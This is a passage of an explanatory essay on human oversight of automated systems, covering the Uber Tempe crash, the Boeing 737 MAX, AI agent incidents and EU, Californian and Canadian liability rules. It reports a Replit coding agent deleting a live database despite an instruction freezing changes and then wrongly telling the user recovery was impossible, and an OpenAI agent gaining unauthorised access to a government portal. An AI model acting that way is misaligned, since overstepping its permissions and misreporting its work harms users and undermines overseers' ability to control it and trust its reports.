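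Vasquez, the safety driver, fits the description only partly. She was the only person convicted, while the company that had removed the second employee and disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking faced no charges, which is the unequal outcome Elish describes. But Vasquez had more control than the term implies. Herzberg would probably have lived if Vasquez had done her job as well as anyone reasonably could, and Vasquez had also broken a rule she could have followed.

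It would be fair to blame the safety driver for using her phone and Uber for relying on her attention without checking it. Prosecutors charged only the driver. A driver who had been watching the road but missed Herzberg in the dark would be a much clearer example of a moral crumple zone.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots of Lion Air flight 610 tried to control their aircraft throughout the emergency, but nobody had told them about the software that was pushing its nose down. Boeing had fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines further forward on the wings, which could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To compensate, it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS tilted part of the tail to bring the nose down, without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS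 used only one at a time.

The pilots formally had the final say. They could move the tail back with switches on their control columns, or cut the power to the motor that moved it. But if they moved it back without cutting the power, MCAS could move it again five seconds later.

On 29 October 2018, the sensor gave a false reading soon after take-off from Jakarta. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before losing control. All 189 people on board died. The pilots also had a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings to deal with. They would have had to recognise that the repeated nose-down movements meant they should use the cut-off switches, but their manual didn't describe MCAS.

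Boeing had expected pilots to recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. According to a US House committee, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator. The NTSB, which assisted the Indonesian inquiry, found that Boeing's tests of pilots' responses hadn't reproduced the other alerts that a faulty sensor could set off. The four-second assumption was therefore based on an easier problem than the one the Lion Air crew faced.

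Indonesia's final report listed nine contributing factors, including reliance on one sensor, information missing from the manual, a badly calibrated replacement sensor, and incomplete records of a fault on the previous flight. No single person controlled more than one or two of these factors.

After the crash, Boeing reminded airlines how to stop unwanted movement of the tail. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 still crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. When a false sensor reading activated MCAS, the crew cut the power to the tail's motor, as Boeing advised. They then had to move the tail with a hand-turned wheel, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the wheel extremely hard to turn. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

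Ethiopian investigators attributed the crash to MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was central, but said the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew, who had left the engines at take-off power while the speed built up. Both points can be true, since the crew might have saved the aircraft by reducing power early, but would have had to think of this while several warnings competed for their attention.

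The pilots had less control than the safety driver in Tempe, so they are better candidates for the moral crumple zone. Boeing's chief executive suggested in 2019 that they hadn't completely followed the procedures, but the blame didn't stay with them. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide, and in 2021 Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had deceived the US aviation regulator about MCAS. Most of the money went to airlines, with $500 million for the victims' families.

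US prosecutors charged only one individual, a former Boeing test pilot accused of misleading the regulator, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. If he was a scapegoat, as his lawyers argued, he wasn't one in Elish's sense, because he wasn't flying either plane. The 737 MAX case shows that a manufacturer can attract most of the blame even when pilots were flying. Boeing did so partly because two crashes within five months had the same cause and both countries published detailed reports. After a single crash, it would have been easier to believe that the crew had made a mistake.

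### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, whose tools create software from users' descriptions. He told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. The agent then deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives.

No independent body investigated, so the public account comes mainly from Lemkin's posts and the response of Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad. Both agree that the freeze on changes was a request and that nothing in the software prevented the agent from breaking it. The agent worked with the live application's database, and its permissions allowed it to delete the contents. Singapore's IMDA warns about limits like this one, which exist only in an agent's instructions.

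Lemkin had no chance to intervene because the agent didn't present the deletion for approval, and he found out only after it had happened. He had chosen the product and given the instruction, but even a badly written approval prompt would have given him more control over the deletion.

Replit had one safeguard outside the conversation, which was the ability to restore an earlier version of the database. The agent told Lemkin this wouldn't work, but he tried it anyway and recovered the data. If he had believed the agent, which was also his main source of information about what had gone wrong, he could have lost the records for good. The agent had also written that it "panicked", and news reports repeated this as a confession. The statement is poor evidence of what caused the error, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation without access to the real cause.

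Masad apologised, called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund. Replit said it would separate test databases from live ones automatically, make restoring data easier, and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Separating the databases is an enforced limit, because an agent that can reach only a test copy can't damage the live database even if it ignores every instruction about it.

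Some commentators blamed Lemkin for trusting an agent with live data. Holding him responsible would have made him a moral crumple zone, since he had little control, but Replit accepted responsibility almost at once. It had good commercial reasons to, since Lemkin had a large following and was describing the problem in public as it unfolded. An unknown customer might have found it harder to get the company to accept responsibility.

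### OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and read some non-public files. Unlike Lemkin, Services Australia was not using the agent involved. OpenAI says the agent did not access patient records, and ministers described the impact as minor.

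OpenAI had built the agent, was running it and had set its task, so the company was developer, deployer and user at once. The agent also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Nobody at OpenAI stepped in during the breach, and Services Australia didn't notice it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light if the company hadn't reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

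Documents the government released on 23 November 2026 show how long the news took to reach people who could act on it. The dates are in Australian time.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent accesses the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident after reviewing past agent activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for security tips from the public |
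| 11 September | Staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness, inform the national cyber intelligence agency and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

The news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office, and 83 of those passed before OpenAI sent its email. The government was slow too, but it accounted for only nine days of the delay. The portal stayed online with the same weakness for over a month after OpenAI knew about it.

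At the hearing on 6 October, Kwon gave two reasons for OpenAI's delay, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, and its staff had seen the incident as a matter for their technical counterparts. He apologised and said OpenAI would now notify those affected even when it had only partial information. The company had also started monitoring training in real time, which he said had allowed it to report a later incident to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. If so, better monitoring may matter more than a greater willingness to notify people, because OpenAI can't report an incident it hasn't found.

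The government's rapid review made 18 recommendations, and the government accepted them all on 10 November. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* describes plans for safety standards and a new regulator that could impose penalties. Some of the recommendations were less firm than the headlines. The third, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), asks the government to "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit. The review also asks for options for a new offence, which Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* describes as failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful activity by a company's AI model. The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027.

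If companies had been required to report incidents within three days of discovering them, Services Australia would have heard by mid-August, almost four weeks earlier than it did. But the agent's activity would still have gone unnoticed for nearly eight weeks before that. A deadline that starts at discovery could even give companies a reason not to look for incidents. The government expects to give companies some protection from penalties if they report promptly, which would reduce this incentive, but a duty to monitor would address it more directly.

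OpenAI has faced few formal consequences so far. Australian police told a parliamentary inquiry that they hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and Head Topics says the company isn't expected to face penalties. This doesn't mean the access was lawful. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at the October hearing and sent Kwon instead, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

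The moral crumple zone doesn't fit this case, because there was no operator to take the blame. Everyone could see which company was responsible, and it apologised, but public accountability was missing. The government published the review's recommendations but not its findings, so Australians don't know exactly what investigators concluded had gone wrong. For the Tempe crash, by contrast, anyone can look up what the car's software was doing 1.2 seconds beforehand.

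Real-time monitoring could bring back the moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Suppose OpenAI assigned one employee to watch the alarms from thousands of agents, and she missed the alarm for a breach. The company could then blame her in its next report, even though she might have had very little chance of preventing the breach.

### The accidents nobody wrote up

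Accident reports are good at showing how a failure happened and which safeguard would have interrupted it. A single case is enough to show that an alert 0.2 seconds before impact comes too late, or that an agent with permission to delete a database can do so. Reports can also reveal failures that experiments would miss, because no experimenter would think to combine switching off a car's automatic emergency braking, removing the second observer and leaving the camera recordings unwatched.

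Accident reports can't show how often such failures occur. The NTSB says Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. If each run covered the full 11.2 miles, that was one death in 560,000 miles, roughly 150 times the average rate on American roads. But this estimate counts only the route where someone died. Even for that route, a single death is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40 times lower to five times higher.

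Accident reports also start from a failure, so they rarely record the times when a person prevented one. An exception is the Lion Air flight the day before the crash, when MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down in the same way. A third pilot happened to be in the cockpit, and the crew used the cut-off switches and landed safely. Investigators examined that flight closely only because the next one crashed. The crew had stopped MCAS without knowing what it was, but anyone who counted only the crashes would conclude that pilots couldn't stop it.

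Companies could collect the cases that accident reports leave out, in which a person prevented the accident. After a safety driver took over from an Uber car, a tablet prompted her to indicate whether the situation had been potentially hazardous. Engineers could replay those situations in a simulator without the driver's intervention and count how many would have ended in a collision. The count would depend on how realistic the simulator was, but it would capture some of the benefit of human control.

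## How law assigns oversight duties and liability

Lawmakers have to decide who must guard against accidents, and courts decide who pays when one happens. Both need some idea of what a person supervising a machine can realistically do. The EU's AI Act spells this out in detail, although its human oversight rules won't apply until the end of 2027.

### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act covers *high-risk* systems, which include safety components of certain products and AI for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, since handling customer complaints isn't one of those purposes. But if the shop also bought a program that ranks applicants for clerk jobs, and a manager used the ranking to decide whom to interview, that program would be high-risk.

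According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the law as amended to July 2026, the provider (roughly, the developer) must design such a program so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can build in safeguards, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The overseer must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

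| What the overseer must be able to do | The manager choosing whom to interview |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions | She knows it misreads career breaks, and notices if it starts ranking every older applicant last |
| Stay aware of automation bias | She knows she may follow the ranking too readily |
| Interpret the output correctly | She can tell whether a score of 7 means "qualified" or "similar to past clerks" |
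| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | She can interview the person it ranked last |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can halt it without losing the applications it hasn't read |

The last two give her what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, and the first and third give her knowledge. Article 14 does less to protect her attention. It doesn't limit how many applications she must judge in an hour, and its main safeguard against careless agreement is that she should know about automation bias.

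Knowing about the bias may not help the manager much. In the experiment with photographs of meals, people facing a wrong suggestion did better when the interface made them wait or answer first. Changing the screen's design would probably help her catch more mistakes than adding a warning, though a provider might argue that a warning satisfies Article 14. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how unevenly the law divides responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers. The provider has to make it possible for her to be aware of the bias, but the deployer decides how many applications she gets and whether to reward her for speed.

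The rule is much more specific for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces on camera to a list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person wrongly confirmed 20% of false matches, and their errors were independent, 4% would get past both. The real figure would be higher, because two people looking at the same blurred photograph are likely to make the same mistake. EU or national law can exempt police, migration and border authorities from the second check as disproportionate, although a false match can do great harm in their work.

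### The deployer's duties

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the shop to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If the accountancy firm's system were high-risk, giving its office manager a new job title would therefore not be enough. But Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and doesn't define "support". A regulator could reasonably interpret "support" to include enough time for each case, though a company with a long queue would probably prefer a narrower reading.

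The shop must also monitor the ranking program, keep the program's automatic logs for at least six months if the shop controls them, and tell applicants that it is using the program. If the shop has reason to think the program is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use of the program and inform the provider and the authorities. These duties belong to the shop, and Article 26 doesn't make the manager personally liable for missing an error.

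A deployer need not control the technology. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the Commission's guidelines for the Act's transparency rules, explains that deployers are those who take responsibility for deciding to deploy a system and for how it is used. A company that hires an advertising agency isn't a deployer if it has no say in whether or how the agency uses AI. Philosophers usually tie blame to control over the outcome, whereas this definition ties duties to the earlier decision to use the system. That makes sense for a duty, because a company that can't change a program can still decide not to use it.

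A deployer can also acquire the provider's duties. If the shop used its refund agent to rank applicants, it would turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one and would have to meet Article 14 itself.

These rules deal with separate companies, but one company may hold every role, as OpenAI did when its agent entered the Medicare portal. A code of practice for providers of general-purpose AI models partly addresses this. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must assign four responsibilities internally: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. For an agent running inside the company, this could at least establish who was responsible for noticing a problem.

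### Adding a person doesn't avoid the rules

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that a provider can't escape the high-risk rules by leaving the final decision to a person, because a human reviewer doesn't change the system's purpose. Human involvement matters only as evidence for an exemption, for instance if the software does a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. Software that tidies the wording of a manager's completed notes might qualify, but a program that profiles applicants can't, however carefully the manager reviews its ranking. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) gives employers a similar warning.

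The European Commission would assess AI agents together even if they split the work, for example if one extracts facts from applications, another scores them and a third arranges interviews.

The European Commission's guidelines on high-risk AI are not yet a firm basis for planning. Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that they were due in February 2026 and came out as a draft on 19 May. Even the final version won't bind the courts. The Commission plans separate guidance on how to comply with the requirements and how responsibilities divide along the supply chain. In the meantime, companies can consult a guide to Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency.

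The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were to start applying in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Lawmakers postponed the rules because technical standards were late and some countries had not set up their authorities in time. The new dates are fixed, even if the standards are late again.

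Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though the rules are stricter for systems meant for public authorities. A ranking program that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 14 for years. Developers who often redesign their software may soon lose the exemption, which gives them a reason to put off improvements.

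### Compensation for defective software

The AI Act sets duties in advance, while the EU's revised Product Liability Directive determines when an injured person can claim compensation. The directive applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

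Outsiders can find it very hard to prove a defect in a complex AI system. Courts can therefore order a company to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once Article 14 applies to medical devices, a patient might use the lack of a working stop button to support a claim against the maker of a surgical robot.

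The directive also addresses part of Matthias's argument about machines that learn. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it was safe enough. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects that its own updates introduce. However, the manufacturer may escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence. An injury from unforeseeable behaviour could therefore still go uncompensated.

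Most of the losses in the earlier refund and records examples fall outside the directive. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data that they don't use professionally. The shop that paid $600 for a $60 kettle suffered a purely financial loss, and the accountancy firm lost professional records. Both would have to rely on their contracts with the developer or on other national law.

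### Blaming the AI

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company or person that developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Defendants can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that someone else shares the fault, or that they couldn't have foreseen what happened. The argument about foreseeability keeps the responsibility gap partly open. The manufacturer of Matthias's lifts couldn't defend itself in a Californian court by saying that the lifts had acted on their own, but it could argue that it had no way of knowing they would strand an executive. Whether that argument succeeded would depend largely on how precisely the court expected the manufacturer to have foreseen the harm.

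A Canadian tribunal had rejected a similar defence two years earlier, without relying on a special statute. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied, but the airline refused.

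Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, found it remarkable that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. Air Canada also pointed to the page the chatbot had linked to, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. He awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

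The decision comes from British Columbia's small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts, but it is a clear example of a deployer being held responsible for its system's statement when no employee had made or approved it. Rivers didn't need to decide how much autonomy the chatbot had, or which employee should have been watching it. If the shop's agent had promised a customer a refund in writing, the shop might have found it similarly hard to disown the promise.

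### The verdict against Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla* was harder because the driver had also made a serious mistake. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance software on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

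Lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, done too little to keep them attentive, and marketed it in a way that encouraged too much trust. Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot on the accelerator had overridden the car's speed control, and said no car of the time could have prevented the crash. McGee accepted some of the blame but said he had expected Autopilot to help if he made a mistake.

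On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, and Tesla's share was $42.6 million. McGee had already settled. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant, bringing its total to about $243 million. Most of that total didn't depend on Tesla's percentage of the fault. With a 10% share and the same punitive damages, Tesla would still have owed about $213 million.

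Tesla said it would appeal, and later that month it asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. The amount it finally pays may therefore differ from the award.

The jury could hold both the driver and the manufacturer responsible, whereas prosecutors in the Uber case charged only the safety driver. Under the EU's directive, a third party's mistake doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes an injured person, so someone in Angulo's position who proved a defect could claim full compensation from the manufacturer, which could then try to recover some of it from the driver.

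### Duties in the terms of use

AI companies also assign oversight duties by contract, usually to the customer. OpenAI's terms of use in 2025 required users to check whether an answer was accurate and suitable for their purpose, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it. Anthropic told users in its consumer terms not to rely on Claude's answers or actions without confirming them independently.

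Anthropic's usage policy set more specific rules for businesses that used Claude to advise people in fields such as law, health care and insurance. A qualified professional had to review the advice before it reached the person advised, and the business had to disclose that it was using AI. OpenAI's general terms left users to decide when a person should review an answer. They also capped OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 or the fees paid over the previous 12 months. Where the law allowed such a cap, a customer on a $20 monthly plan could recover at most $240 under that clause.

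A duty to check is easier to write than to perform. Most participants in "Looks Fine to Me" did some extra checking but still left most of the silent defects unfixed. A clause requiring users to verify everything may help a company in a dispute without preventing many mistakes.

Such clauses also have legal limits. They don't bind a pedestrian or a job applicant who never accepted them, and the revised directive doesn't let manufacturers contract out of liability to injured people. A provider that prohibits high-risk uses in its terms may still fall under the high-risk rules. Under its draft guidelines, the European Commission would disregard the ban if the provider's marketing or examples promoted those uses. A general-purpose assistant could also count as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses.

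### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI safety, gives developers more of the work. Its more than 100 contributors come from 13 countries and include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles and divides the tasks under each between developers and deployers. The table covers the three principles closest to human control.

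| Principle | Developer | Deployer | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent | Puts the stop controls outside the agent's reasoning, where it can't tamper with them | Decides what should trigger an intervention | Whoever controls the environment where the agent runs undoes its effects if necessary |
| People can understand its decisions | Builds displays that explain its plans, tools and intermediate steps | Decides which important decisions to flag to users | The industry agrees on how agents explain their actions to people and to each other |
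| People oversee it at defined points | Makes the agent able to pause and ask, and uses its record to decide when it needs fewer approvals | Chooses the kind of oversight to suit the risk and how easily someone can reverse an action | Whoever coordinates several agents keeps oversight consistent across them |

The duty to undo an agent's effects goes further than the stop button in Article 14. Stopping the accountancy firm's agent after it had deleted 4,200 records would have achieved little. If the agent worked on the developer's servers, the developer would have to restore the records. If it worked on the firm's own computers, the firm would have to restore them, but it had no backup. The principles also apply to ordinary agents, so they would cover the refund agent that the AI Act probably leaves out.

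Nobody has to follow them, and Bengio and colleagues describe the Consensus as a scientific document rather than a policy one. But a court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care could treat such a list as evidence of good practice, particularly when the developer's own staff contributed to it.

The companion report also acknowledges that approving each action is already difficult. Microsoft has proposed sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to people, and researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to deliberately wear reviewers down with requests. Bengio and colleagues suggest relaxing the approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. Relaxing them would suit small refunds, where errors are common enough to count. It is riskier for database deletions, because an agent with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster will nearly always have a perfect record.

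### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green rejects the assumption behind most of these rules, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) compares what 41 policies expect of people with research on how people use algorithms. It concludes that people generally can't do the oversight the policies call for, because they follow bad recommendations and override good ones, and explanations don't reliably help.

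Green's second criticism is that such policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt software that it would otherwise have to reject, because an official will check each result. If the software then harms someone, the agency and the developer can blame the official. An interviewee in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly complains that too many people treat oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is overseeing it.

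Green proposes moving the burden of proof from the official to the institution. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all. If it planned to rely on human oversight, it would need evidence that people could provide that oversight. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could proceed only with approval.

The AI Act partly answers the criticism that human oversight legitimises bad systems. It requires oversight in addition to other safeguards, particularly for risks that remain after those safeguards are applied, and the draft guidelines prevent providers from avoiding the rules by adding a human reviewer. But Article 14 does not explicitly require evidence of how many errors real overseers catch, so a program could have all the right controls even if its manager never uses them.

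The evidence on people's abilities is also less one-sided than Green's conclusion suggests. People who approved each action caught a far larger share of the bad ones in Yan's experiment than in Anthropic's test. A blanket rule for or against human review would not account for that difference. Green's demand for evidence handles it better, because an agency would have to test its own officials on its own cases.

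Green's alternative could fail in the same way as the oversight it replaces, because a committee might approve a vendor's favourable test results as readily as a tired clerk approves refunds. The committee would have some advantages over the clerk, since it makes one decision about thousands of cases, has weeks to make it, and can ask for more data. Green was also writing about governments, which owe the public an explanation in a way that private companies don't. For companies, a regulator or an independent auditor would have to do the reviewing.

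### Responsible in court, safe in use

Statutes and judgments can show who had a duty, which excuses a court accepted and who had to pay. They are much weaker evidence about which division of control is safest. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal held Air Canada responsible for one wrong answer, but did not establish whether its chatbot made more mistakes than its call centre. The Tesla jury considered one driver and one crash and did not compare crash rates with and without Autopilot. Its finding of 33% fault doesn't mean that better driver monitoring would prevent a third of such crashes.

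Lawsuits are an unrepresentative sample of failures. Someone has to notice the harm, identify a defendant and think the claim worth pursuing. A customer who loses $60 seldom sues, and a rejected applicant may never learn that a program misread her application. Many of the strongest claims end in private settlements, as the one between Uber and Elaine Herzberg's family did, so they produce no court findings.

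Liability can discourage companies from collecting better evidence of how well their staff catch errors. If a company tests its clerks and finds that they miss most of the planted errors, a claimant's lawyer may later ask for the results, while a company that has never run the test has no results to hand over. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by making the tests compulsory.

The technical standards that delayed the AI Act could require the provider of a ranking program to plant errors among realistic applications and report how many a trained manager catches in her first ten minutes and after two hours. Deployers could repeat the test with their own staff and workloads. Regulators would then know whether an overseer who satisfies Article 14 on paper can do what it requires.
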